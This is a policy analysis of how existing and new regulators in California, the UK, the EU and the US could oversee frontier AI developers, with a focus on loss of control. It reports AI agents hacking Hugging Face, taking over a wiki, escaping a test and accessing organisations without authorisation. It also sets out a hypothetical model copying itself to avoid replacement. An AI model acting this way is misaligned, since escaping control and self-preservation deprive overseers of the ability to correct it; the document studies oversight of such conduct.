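Protecting the targets also depends on thousands of organisations securing their own systems well. At the California hearing, Anthropic's witness described attackers breaking into roughly 30 water systems in Minnesota in a single night in July, with no known use of AI. The equipment was directly reachable from the internet, and she recommended firewalls and passwords. California alone has more than 1,300 water districts, some very small. Even perfect defences in every sector would leave the model running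 inside the developer's company, where it might be helping to train its successor.

The remaining option is to widen an existing regulator's remit. OpenAI fought California's first frontier AI bill, SB 1047, and now wants the state to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Arnold and Llerena would have developers report unexpected or dangerous events before anyone is hurt, and would give officials more information about unreleased models and the power to adjust the rules and investigate. They also want reports to reach people who can act on them, since some state laws restrict the sharing of what companies disclose about internal use. California could do most of this quickly because Cal OES already has the staff and portal to receive reports.

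The legislature has to widen a regulator's remit. British regulators cannot extend their own remits, and since a 2024 Supreme Court ruling, American courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. Legislative change can take years. The FDA reversed its position and claimed jurisdiction over tobacco in 1996, the Supreme Court rejected the claim in 2000, and Congress granted the power in 2009.

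Reports are also the easiest of the six powers to add. In September 2026 a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked the US Senate for binding safety standards set by government and mandatory independent audits of advanced models. To enforce such standards, an emergency office would need people who could test models, a right to enter laboratories and the authority to halt a training run. California could build all that inside Cal OES, which might save time, but it would effectively be creating a new frontier AI regulator within an existing agency.

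## Can existing regulators coordinate well enough? The UK from 2023 to 2026

The UK has relied on sector regulators for AI since March 2023, which makes it the longest test of this approach. Rishi Sunak's government introduced it, and Keir Starmer's government promised to add a law on the most powerful models. That law had not been passed when Andy Burnham's government took office in July 2026.

### A risk unit, a small fund and a round of plans

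In November 2023 ministers said they were setting up the central AI risk function planned in the white paper, according to the law firm Bristows' *AI Governance Update*. The function was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which was then in charge of AI policy.

The government also launched AISI that month, then called the AI Safety Institute. It grew out of a taskforce on frontier models that ministers had given £100 million earlier in the year. Developers agreed to let AISI test some models before release. From the start, the people who could examine a frontier model worked in a different institution from the people who could give orders to companies.

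Ministers published their formal response to the white paper consultation on 6 February 2024 and pledged to invest in regulators and research, as Lewis Silkin's *UK regulation of AI and large language models* (2024) records. The regulators' share was £10 million, or about £770,000 each if divided equally among 13 regulators. That would pay for seven or eight specialists for a year at £100,000 each. The money was a useful start for a regulator with no AI staff, but it was not a permanent budget.

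The government also asked leading regulators to publish plans by 30 April 2024, covering the risks in their fields, their skills and their work for the coming year. To write the plans, regulators had to review all three, and outsiders could then hold them to what they had published. But each regulator covered only its own remit, so even a perfect set of plans could leave out a model that nobody had yet put to use.

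The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) was confident that this was enough for the time being. Its *Government Response* (2024) to a House of Lords report on large language models, issued that April, agreed that Britain should not delay action at home while it waited for international consensus, and added that the government had already empowered expert regulators to address AI risks. "Empowered" overstated the change, since the regulators had received money and guidance but no new powers over the developers of frontier models.

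Ministers could build on the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), a purely coordinating body that predates the white paper. The competition, communications and data protection regulators formed it in July 2020, and the FCA joined later. Its members share research and jointly advise firms, and they have gathered evidence on AI agents.

### What three regulators told Parliament

On 4 February 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights questioned three of the 13 or more UK regulators with AI remits about how well this arrangement was working. The three were Ofcom, which supervises communications and online safety, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), which enforces equality law.

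The regulators' resources differed greatly. Andrew Breeze of Ofcom said Ofcom had about 100 technology experts and around 60 specialists in AI and machine learning, and was equipped to keep up. Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs the EHRC, said its budget had stayed at £17.1 million since 2012, when that was the minimum it needed to carry out its statutory functions. She described this as a 35% cut over ten years, during which the commission had also taken on new duties. The government had promised to discuss regulators' future needs before the last spending review, but it did not do so with the EHRC.

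All three complained about the pace of change. Stephenson pointed out that live facial recognition came into use in 2016 and that the government was only now looking into regulating it.

The witnesses were less worried about their legal powers, at least within their own remits. William Malcolm of the ICO said it could already intervene when a company misused personal data. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 would also let it compel witnesses and require a company to pay for a technical report by an outside expert. The ICO could use such a report to examine a model, even before release because its remit extends to training, but only in a case about personal data.

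None of the three can keep an AI product off the market by refusing to approve it. Companies must consult the ICO before some high-risk uses of personal data, but it has no veto. Ofcom's powers begin when a company uses AI in a field Ofcom regulates. Breeze said Ofcom's contact with AISI was very helpful because Ofcom has no powers over earlier stages.

Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour member of the committee, asked why AI should not have its own regulator when medicines do. Breeze replied that if AI is like electricity, government can leave it to the regulators of the sectors it affects most, but if it is more like a drug, it may need something more specific. He did not choose between the two, but said Ofcom would want any coordinating body to delegate matters within Ofcom's expertise. Stephenson also called the question a live debate and said the first step was to fund existing regulators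 properly, including for joint work. Malcolm gave no view.

Computer Weekly reported that the regulators favoured a coordinating body over a single super-regulator. Their answers were more guarded, and existing regulators have an interest in the outcome. Still, Stephenson's priority seems sound, because a government that will not fund its existing regulators may not fund a new one either.

### The minister's defence

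Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister at DSIT, defended the approach before the same committee on 25 February (Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, transcript, 2026). He argued that AI is a general-purpose method, more like the internet than a medicine, and that the law should hold people to the same duties whether they use AI or simpler statistics. He said government regulates best when it can name a particular harm, so most regulators check compliance after release, and AISI helps developers reduce the worst risks beforehand.

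The argument works for a biased hiring program, because the equality regulator can act once the program is in use. It is weak for loss of control, because AISI cannot compel a developer to act and no regulator checks compliance afterwards.

Chakrabarti asked which regulators could block an AI system if someone found a serious risk early on. Narayan's main example was the legal conditions on automated decisions about people. Those conditions might stop a bank from letting software refuse loans with no chance of human review, but they do not apply to a developer that uses an agent to write code in its own laboratory.

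Dame Chi Onwurah then asked whether the government had completed an analysis of the gaps in AI regulation, which a Commons committee had requested in 2023. Narayan said he had "not seen a single look" of that kind. He cited one gap in online safety that ministers had found and acted on, but did not know whether regulators outside his department had reviewed their own remits. This evidence was damaging because the sector approach had always needed somebody to check for gaps between remits, and nearly three years after the white paper the minister for AI could not produce that analysis.

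Onwurah also raised a December 2025 AISI report in which testers got around the safeguards of every system they tried. She asked whether ministers would give AISI a statutory basis. Narayan saw no reason to, because he believed AISI had better access to models before release than any other body in the world, but he promised to keep the matter under review. AISI still relied on developers' goodwill for that access.

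Microsoft called the government's AI plan a sensible start, and Meta described the British strategy as in some respects "a global model", according to Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK*. Both companies are subject to the UK's regulators, so neither is a neutral judge of whether those regulators have enough power.

### The promised law on the most powerful models

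Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful AI models. The King's Speech of July 2024, which set out the new government's legislative programme, repeated the aim but did not list a bill. According to City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK’s broken AI policy*, Peter Kyle, Keir Starmer's first technology secretary, warned at the Munich Security Conference that losing control of advanced AI systems would be catastrophic.

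Ministers had first planned the bill as a narrow measure on large language models. By June 2025 they had put it off for at least a year to prepare a broader one that would also cover copyright, according to Tech Monitor's *UK defers AI regulation bill*, which cites The Guardian. This tied a fairly small safety proposal to a much harder dispute over copyright between creative industries and AI companies.

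Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told the Joint Committee on Human Rights in October 2025 that ministers had become uncritical of AI and now favoured deregulation. They had asked regulators to explain how they would support economic growth, promised to cut the cost of regulation to business by 25%, and dropped algorithmic bias from AISI's stated agenda when they renamed the institute. He said that AI was regulated in the UK "only incidentally and not well", and that the consultation on the bill had been delayed again.

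Birtwistle also thought the bill too narrow, because ministers had said it would address future models rather than current ones. That was a fair complaint for most of the harms he was discussing, in areas from recruitment to benefits. But a narrow bill might have been more useful for loss of control, since the models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did not yet exist when ministers first promised the law.

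In December 2025, Politico reported that a bill was very unlikely, and Kyle's successor, Liz Kendall, all but confirmed it, according to Influence's *December AI policy update* (2025). No minister seems to have formally announced the bill's cancellation. In July 2026, Burnham abolished DSIT, the department responsible for the bill. AI policy and dealings with AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, according to MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026). Privacy Laws & Business' *DSIT scrapped and new AI minister appointed* explains that other duties went to the business and culture departments.

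Narayan kept the AI brief and gained a seat in the Cabinet, the first AI minister to have one, according to Akin Gump's *First Cabinet-Level UK AI Minister*. That put AI closer to the prime minister. But critics expected the division among three departments to slow legislation and weaken coordination, while supporters hoped for a more joined-up policy eventually, according to Howse and Figueiredo (2026), in *What will the UK tech ministry's abolition mean for policy and regulation?*

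Narayan gave a new reason for not legislating that autumn. Breese reports that Narayan claimed Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the energy and data centres to build it and its copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model there. He said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, thought this overstated English law. A developer that trains on unlicensed work in the UK risks a civil claim from the owners, but the law does not forbid the training. A developer with enough licensed material would have no copyright problem. Liability also depends on where the copying happens. Getty Images dropped part of its case against Stability AI, the maker of an image generator, after accepting that there was no evidence of training in the UK. Copyright law, as a safeguard against loss of control, would at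 best move the training run to another country, and British companies could still use the model.

### Burnham's position in December 2026

Burnham changed the government's tone on 30 November, when he told the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs, that humans must always keep control of AI. His reason, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), was that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, in ways people could not fully understand or be sure of controlling. In February, Narayan had welcomed a shift in international discussions away from "super long-term risk" and toward everyday experience, but by November the prime minister was describing an approaching tipping point.

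AISI played a large part in this. Its directors wrote to Burnham the day before, and AISI published their letter as de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. Burnham read parts of it to the MPs, and Byrne's transcript includes them. The directors wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models, which appeared to be speeding up development. They believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI's capabilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They also found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that these would work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

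Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. It can settle disputes between departments and press ministers to act, which the old risk function could not, but it has no powers over developers. The Budget provided £500 million on top of £200 million from the last spending review. That money covers tests of frontier AI, cyber defences, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. The announcement gives no separate figure for AISI or the regulators.

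Britain has no timetable for an AI bill. Burnham indicated that countries should agree common principles first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). He wants G20 members to adopt a "Manchester Compact" at their summit in November 2027, though he accepted that governments might have to start on safeguards sooner. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill offers a way to add some requirements in the meantime, but Burnham conceded that it does not fully address AI.

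The Joint Committee on Human Rights wanted an AI-wide regulator. The government replied on 20 November, six days after the deadline, and stressed the continuing role of existing specialist regulators. Two days before the reply, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee had asked for statutory access to models, among other powers.

Seeking international agreement first has some logic, because foreign developers would find a common standard harder to avoid than a British one. But it is the opposite of what DSIT told the Lords in April 2024, and it depends on governments that may not agree. Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* reported that in September Burnham offered Britain to the United Nations as an "honest broker" for a single set of global standards, hours after President Trump had told the same meeting that he would resist attempts to rein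 in superintelligence. Britain had also not joined a declaration led by Finland that called for human control of AI and mandatory checks before release, *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules* (Wingate, 2026) reported on 22 September.

Parliament does not need to wait for all of this before passing a law. It could require developers that sell models in the UK to report serious incidents and give AISI access, then amend the details if the G20 later agreed on something different.

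### Money, political will and design

Critics sometimes understate what the sector approach has achieved. Ofcom and the ICO have been able to act without waiting for Parliament to create an AI regulator. Ofcom hired specialists, and the ICO published guidance on bias and has for five years run a scheme that lets firms test new products under its supervision. The two regulators were also working together on X's chatbot, Grok, with Ofcom investigating under online safety law and the ICO dealing with personal data.

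Ministers also tried to close a gap in this approach. Ofcom could regulate chatbots that searched the web or let users share content, but other chatbots might fall outside the Online Safety Act, so ministers sought powers to bring them in. In this case the harm was easy to understand, bereaved parents were pressing for action on online safety, and an obvious regulator already existed. Few of these conditions hold for a model in a developer's laboratory.

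A shortage of money explains many of the failures. The EHRC told MPs that it had strong powers to gather evidence of discrimination but too few people to use them. It had supported an Uber Eats courier who could not log on to work because facial recognition software failed to recognise him. He could not have afforded to go to court alone. A new regulator with the same £17.1 million would also have to turn people away. Ministers chose to spend more elsewhere, giving the taskforce that became AISI ten times as much as they gave all the regulators together in February 2024. City AM reported that ministers offered regulators another £2.7 million in 2025, but this was for the regulators' own trials of AI systems.

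Other failures came from ministers' choices. The white paper provided for a central search for gaps, and nothing in the design prevented the government from doing one or from passing a law on frontier models. Starmer's government accepted that sector regulators were not enough and held a large majority, but did not introduce a bill in two years. A frontier regulator or an AI-wide regulator would also have needed legislation, so this delay counts against British governments more than against any one design.

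The limits of coordination come more from the design itself. Breeze thought four members was about right for the DRCF, partly because a larger group is harder to coordinate. Four regulators have six relationships to maintain, while 13 have 78. The forum works partly because it is small, but its size leaves out most regulators with AI remits, including the EHRC, which had joined it for a single project on fairness. A central body could replace many of those relationships with one for each regulator, but only if the regulators had to answer its requests. Elizabeth Denham, a former information commissioner, wanted legal channels for sharing information and compulsory audit powers, so that companies could not play one regulator off against another, according to Computer Weekly.

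A second weakness of the design is that some fields have no strong regulator. Stephenson described the tax authority's attempt to find people who claimed child benefit after leaving the country. In 63% of the cases it flagged, the claimant had not left permanently. Some had flown out and come home across the land border between Ireland and Northern Ireland, so the data did not show their return. Better coordination between Ofcom and the ICO would not have given tax and benefits a specialist regulator.

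The design is weakest on loss of control. When the committee's chair asked whether anything could fall between the three regulators, Breeze replied that "nothing immediately springs to mind", although he mentioned chatbots as an uncertain case. Malcolm later accepted that there were open questions about the underlying models. These were reasonable answers from people whose job is to know their own remits, but they show how a risk that belongs to no sector can go unmentioned. No regulator had the task of supervising frontier developers, so none asked Parliament for the missing powers. The warning that moved the prime minister came from AISI instead.

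## Does a central office work in practice? The EU AI Office

Under the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, the AI Office alone supervises general-purpose models, including those made by frontier developers. Authorities in the 27 member states, many of them sector regulators, supervise most of the AI systems that people and companies use. This is a version of the two-layer design, although the Office has had the power to enforce its rules only since 2 August 2026.

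### How the Act divides the work

The Act distinguishes AI models from AI systems, which are the finished products that companies build around models. A provider is the company that develops a model or system and puts it on the market. Article 88 gives the European Commission exclusive power over providers of general-purpose models. National market surveillance authorities, which check products on sale and can withdraw them, supervise AI systems by default.

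Each member state can use one such authority or several. Spain decided to create a dedicated AI authority before the Act had passed, and Bassini (2023), in *Which Governance for AI?*, wanted every member state to have one. Bassini thought no existing regulator had a better claim to oversee AI than the others, because AI raises problems in data protection, competition and media law. But a new authority that enforced data protection rules might contradict the data protection regulator, and one that didn't enforce them might have little to do. Bassini proposed that existing regulators keep their powers and that the new authority help them cooperate.

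In July 2026 the EU changed the division between Brussels and the member states through the Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The AI Office now has exclusive responsibility for two kinds of AI system:

- systems built on a general-purpose model by the model's own developer or another company in the same group, such as ChatGPT;
- systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine.

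The first category has exceptions. National authorities still supervise products under EU safety law, such as medical devices and lifts, as well as systems for critical infrastructure and the courts. They also supervise certain systems that police forces, border authorities and financial institutions provide. They supervise deployers too, unless the deployer belongs to the same corporate group as the provider.

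| Example | Supervisor of the model | Supervisor of the AI system | Supervisor of its use |
|---|---|---|---|
| An accountancy firm uses ChatGPT | AI Office | AI Office | National authority |
| An employer uses a hiring program that a software firm built on another company's model | AI Office | National authority | National authority |
| A bank builds a credit-scoring program on a model it bought | AI Office | National financial supervisor | National financial supervisor |
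| A hospital uses a diagnostic device sold by the model's own developer | AI Office | National authority | National authority |

The Omnibus strengthened the EU's sector rules as well as its central office. It removed machinery from most of the AI Act and required the Commission to add equivalent AI requirements to the machinery rules. By August 2027 the Commission must also identify other products whose own safety laws protect people at least as well as the Act does, so that manufacturers need not meet both sets of requirements.

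A national authority that suspects a provider under the Office's supervision can ask the Office to act, and the Office has up to four months to say whether it will. Four months may be reasonable for a badly labelled chatbot, but it would be far too long for an agent that was moving customers' money without permission. The Office can reply sooner.

### A function of the Commission

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, not an independent agency. According to the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act defines the Office as a "function" of the Commission and treats every reference to it as a reference to the Commission, so a fine or a recall would legally be a Commission decision. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, is also in charge of making Europe less dependent on foreign technology,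 so the same politician promotes the industry and oversees its regulation.

This arrangement has a legal reason as well as a political one. Since a 1958 judgment, the EU's top court has limited how much discretion the institutions can delegate to other bodies, and deciding whether a model is too dangerous to sell involves a lot of discretion.

### From a letter to a recall

The strictest duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning risks that come from the most capable models and could spread widely through the EU. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to pose such risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing this threshold, or of learning that it will, and can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can change the threshold without a new Act. It can also designate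 a model below the threshold because of its abilities or number of users, so it can cover a dangerous model trained with less computation if someone identifies the danger.

Under Article 55, providers of these models must test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. If the Office doubts that a provider is doing this, it has four main powers:

1. **Request information.** Article 91 lets it demand documents, such as the results of safety tests.
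2. **Evaluate the model.** Article 92 applies if the information is insufficient or the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, for example after a warning from its scientific panel. It can require access to the model, including the source code, and appoint outside experts to do the testing.
3. **Order changes.** Under Article 93 it can tell a provider to comply with its duties, or to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. It can also restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. The Office may discuss the problem with the provider first and make the provider's promises binding.
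4. **Fine the provider.** The maximum under Article 101 is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models*, also reports. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million. One with €100 million could pay up to €15 million, or 15% of its turnover.

Providers have had to comply since August 2025, but the Act delayed the Office's power to enforce the rules until August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

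The Omnibus gave the Office new powers over the AI systems it supervises. Officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records and question its staff. They can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until the company cooperates. These powers do not extend to the models. Officials could search a developer's Dublin office for evidence about its chatbot, but they would have to use Article 92 to examine the underlying model. In any case, most frontier developers train their models outside the EU.

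The Act also does not expressly give the Office the power to stop a training run. The Office might try to do so by ordering a provider to reduce a risk, but nobody has tested whether the Act allows this. Withdrawing a model from the EU market would put strong commercial pressure on its developer, but the developer could still use the model in its own laboratory.

### What the Code requires on loss of control

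The AI Act defines systemic risk in general terms. The details are in the Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which independent experts drafted and the Commission endorsed in 2025. For models with systemic risk, signatories must always assess four risks: cyber offence, harmful manipulation, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and loss of control. They must assess loss of control even if they consider it too speculative.

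A signatory first writes a safety framework that sets out levels of risk and which of them it will accept. It then looks for ways people might lose control of the model, and tests the model for relevant abilities and tendencies, such as deceiving its overseers or copying itself. If the risk is unacceptable under the framework, the signatory must not go ahead with developing, releasing or using the model until it has reduced the risk. It must also give the Office a report on the model and, in most cases, have outside experts evaluate it.

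Suppose a model is told that a newer version will replace it, and in three out of 100 tests it tries to copy itself to another computer. If the developer's framework treats any such attempt as unacceptable, the developer must correct the model or add safeguards, then test it again. If the framework allows attempts that existing safeguards would block, the developer may be able to go ahead. The Office can challenge the framework, but the Code sets no maximum number of attempts.

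Signatories must also reassess risks after serious incidents. Under the Code, they have two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including one in which a model copies its own weights out of the company. Both deadlines are shorter than California's 15 days, and the cybersecurity category covers breaches that injure nobody.

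A deadline is only useful if companies meet it. OpenAI reported its agents' takeover of a German wiki. However, Soares (2026) writes in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that the company did not report a May incident in which its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. The Commission has acknowledged that the Act required a report.

The Code covers internal deployment to some extent. A developer's report to the Office must describe the versions it uses internally and any role the model plays in developing other models. Its security measures must also account for the risk that a model itself will steal data or sabotage work. But the report is due around the time a model goes on the EU market, so a developer might not have to submit one for a model it never intends to sell.

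Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* that most leading Western developers have signed the Code, with Meta the notable exception. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which includes loss of control. No major Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories in August 2025. A company that does not sign must still comply with the Act and show the Commission how it does so. Signing does not guarantee compliance either, because the codes have limited legal effect and create no presumption of conformity, according to the Omnibus.

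### A model that nobody in Europe can buy

The Commission told Soares that providers must deal with systemic risks, including loss of control, from the start of a model's large pre-training run until the model is retired.

The Act's text gives this view some support. Its recitals, which explain the law but do not create duties, exempt models that a company uses purely for internal processes. Under the same recitals, however, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations.

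But Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a trial of a system for its intended purpose. A model's escape from a test does not fit that definition well, even if it damages real computers. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the AI Act is product legislation and that there is no clear consensus on how the Office's powers apply to models still in testing.

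The Office's position depends partly on the developer's plans:

- If the model is already on sale in the EU, the Office has a strong case for asking about the developer's internal use of it too.
- If the developer plans to sell the model in the EU but has not done so, the Commission's interpretation covers it, but a court might give more weight to the exclusion in Article 2.
- If the developer will only ever use the model in its own laboratory in California, the Office's case is weakest. The Act defines placing on the market as making a model available in the EU, and putting a system into service as supplying it for use there.

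The last case matters most for loss of control. If the developer used such a model to build a successor and sold the successor in Europe, the Office could ask how the earlier model had contributed. But by then the earlier model might have been running for months with extensive access to the developer's computers.

In the Hugging Face case, the Office may have a stronger basis for acting on GPT-5.6 Sol than on the unreleased model that OpenAI was also testing. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission declined to comment when journalists asked which versions of the models were available in the EU.

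### The first four months

The Commission was in contact with the companies before it could enforce the Act. On 31 July, officials said they were in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about the hacking incidents (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, Reuters). But Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the Act for the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post (高, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, Yicai, 2026).

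The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, about three weeks after it gained its powers, Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Commission confirmed on 1 September that the requests involved more than 30 providers, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026). Some requests were about the safety of the most advanced models, and others were about copyright and training data. The Commission did not name the recipients. Virkkunen said the Commission had not written to every provider because it was already in close dialogue with some, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (Nemko Digital, 2026).

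On 11 September a Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, told providers it was "high time" they got their advanced models under control. He said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases. According to Cornelißen, the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in public in connection with particular incidents.

In October, Virkkunen disclosed at a summit in Dublin that the Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the Hugging Face attack and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described this as the first enforcement test of the rules. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reported that the Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. By early December, the Office had announced no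 fines, compulsory evaluations or orders against a model.

Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began, about one for each provider that received a request. Eight think tanks asked for 160 staff by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). AI Founders expects the Office to enforce the rules selectively and in response to complaints until it grows. The Omnibus promises the Office "adequate resources" but leaves the amount to the ordinary EU budget process. The Office can recover its costs from companies that break the rules for AI systems, but only after it has done the work.

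The Office has some outside help. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, which had recently met for the first time, and a confidential channel through which people who work with AI providers can report violations. The channel could be especially useful for internal deployment, where there are no customers to complain.

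Many member states were slower. The deadline for telling the Commission which body would act as their single point of contact for market surveillance was August 2025, but only eight had done so by March 2026. The Omnibus listed delays in setting up national authorities and writing technical standards among its reasons for postponing the rules on high-risk systems. Rules for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and rules for AI in regulated products moved to 2 August 2028.

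The postponement did not affect the Office's powers over general-purpose models. So for more than a year, the EU can act against the developer of a model used in hiring even though the Act's main duties for hiring programs do not yet apply. Other laws, including those on discrimination and data protection, still apply.

### Banks and their several supervisors

In banking, a new layer of AI supervision can conflict with a strong sector regulator. The European Central Bank (ECB) directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area. It already examined banks' use of AI for model risk, the danger that a bank will lose money because it relies on a faulty model. After negotiators agreed on the AI Act, policy insiders warned of a turf war between financial supervisors and the new AI regulators, according to the Risk.net article *Europe’s new AI Act threatens supervisory ‘chaos’ for banks*.

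Suppose a large bank in the euro area uses AI to score loan applications. The ECB wants the score to predict defaults accurately, because bad loans could weaken the bank. The authority enforcing the AI Act also wants accurate predictions, but is concerned about applicants' rights too. If one variable improves the predictions but disadvantages women, the authority might tell the bank to remove it. The ECB might then require the bank to hold more capital because its predictions had become less reliable. The bank would have to pay for both decisions, even though both could be correct.

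The Act tries to reduce this friction. Under Article 74, the national financial supervisor normally checks a bank's high-risk AI systems and must pass anything relevant on to the ECB. Banks can also meet some of the Act's management requirements through internal controls they already need under financial law. The Omnibus kept financial institutions' own systems out of the AI Office's exclusive remit. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, confirms that national authorities will supervise them.

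But the exception covers only systems that financial institutions *provide*. If the bank bought a scoring program from the company that developed the underlying model, the AI Office would supervise the seller, the national financial supervisor the bank's use of the program, and the ECB the risk to the bank. A complaint about an unfair score might require all three to share evidence. The dispute is still largely a prediction, because most of the Act's duties for credit scoring do not apply until December 2027.

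This friction is a reasonable argument for letting financial supervisors oversee bank lending, and the EU has mostly done so. It is a much weaker argument against supervising the model centrally, because the ECB has no particular expertise in judging whether a model will try to escape from a test.

### Politics, staff and time

The Office's dependence on the Commission is a problem because the Commission also negotiates trade with the United States, where most of the leading developers are based. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, warned Bertuzzi that the Trump administration could treat enforcement as an attack on American commercial interests. Stan also reports that the United States has threatened tariffs. A Commission that wanted a trade deal might delay a recall that its own technical staff recommended, and outsiders would find it hard to prove this.

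Defenders can point out that the Commission has sought to fine Google under the EU's digital markets law despite American objections. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), Virkkunen has also promised to keep enforcing the AI Act. Companies can challenge fines in the EU's courts, which protects them from arbitrary decisions, but the courts offer the public much less protection if the Commission is too lenient. An independent agency would be further removed from trade negotiations, though it would still need money and political support, both of which Benifei requested for the present Office.

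The staff shortage seems more damaging. The Office can hire specialist safety firms, so it can do more than its permanent officials could alone. But it needs enough experts of its own to choose the right tests and judge the results, and companies compete for the same people.

The Office also has a wide remit, which covers chatbots, AI on large platforms, copyright summaries, labels on AI-generated images and the risks of the most capable models. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology warned the Commission against spending all its enforcement resources on cyber offence and loss of control, because fundamental rights and wider risks to society matter too. Axel Voss, a German member of the Parliament, wanted the Office to align with the priorities of the officials who regulate online platforms. Both requests are understandable, but the Office has 36 evaluators, and either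 request could take some of them away from testing frontier models. Parliament and the member states could prevent this by giving the team that works on loss of control its own budget.

Criticism of the slow start is only partly fair, because legislators chose the one-year delay and the Office sent its first letters within weeks of gaining its powers. Four months is also a short time for an investigation that might end in a large fine and a court case. But Uuk, who follows the Act for a campaign group, the Future of Life Institute, is right that information requests alone will not enforce it. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, pointed out to Soares that a provider threatened with the withdrawal of its model could say it had switched to a different one. Pandit wanted regulators to spell out the safeguards they could require, such as restricting a model's internet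 access until the provider fixed the fault.

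## What powers would a new body have? Proposals in the United States

The EU placed its regulator of frontier developers inside an existing institution, and the main American bills of December 2026 would do the same. Each would create a frontier regulator in the US Commerce Department, where CAISI already tests models by agreement with developers. None of the bills is law. They differ most in the power they would give the regulator over unreleased models.

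### From a licensing body to the Commerce Department

In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a framework for an independent body that would license AI. The licensing would have covered developers of sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, and of models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To keep a licence, a developer would have had to test its models before release and report incidents. This scope would have made the body a mix of a frontier regulator and something closer to an AI-wide one.

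Michael Bennet, a Democratic senator from Colorado, wanted a regulator for online platforms, as Tom Wheeler did. His Digital Platform Commission Act, first introduced in 2022, would have created a five-member federal commission. In 2023 he revised the bill to make clear that it covered companies whose products generate content with AI. The commission's remit would have included public chatbots, but probably not models used only by a developer's own staff.

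President Biden spread the work across existing departments instead. His executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the Commerce Department about training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations and share their safety test results. The Energy Department worked on nuclear and biological risks, and the Department of Homeland Security on critical infrastructure. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. The Commerce Department kept its AI Safety Institute, which Howard Lutnick, the new commerce secretary, turned into CAISI. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* points out that CAISI exists by Lutnick's decision rather than by statute, so a later secretary could presumably close it.

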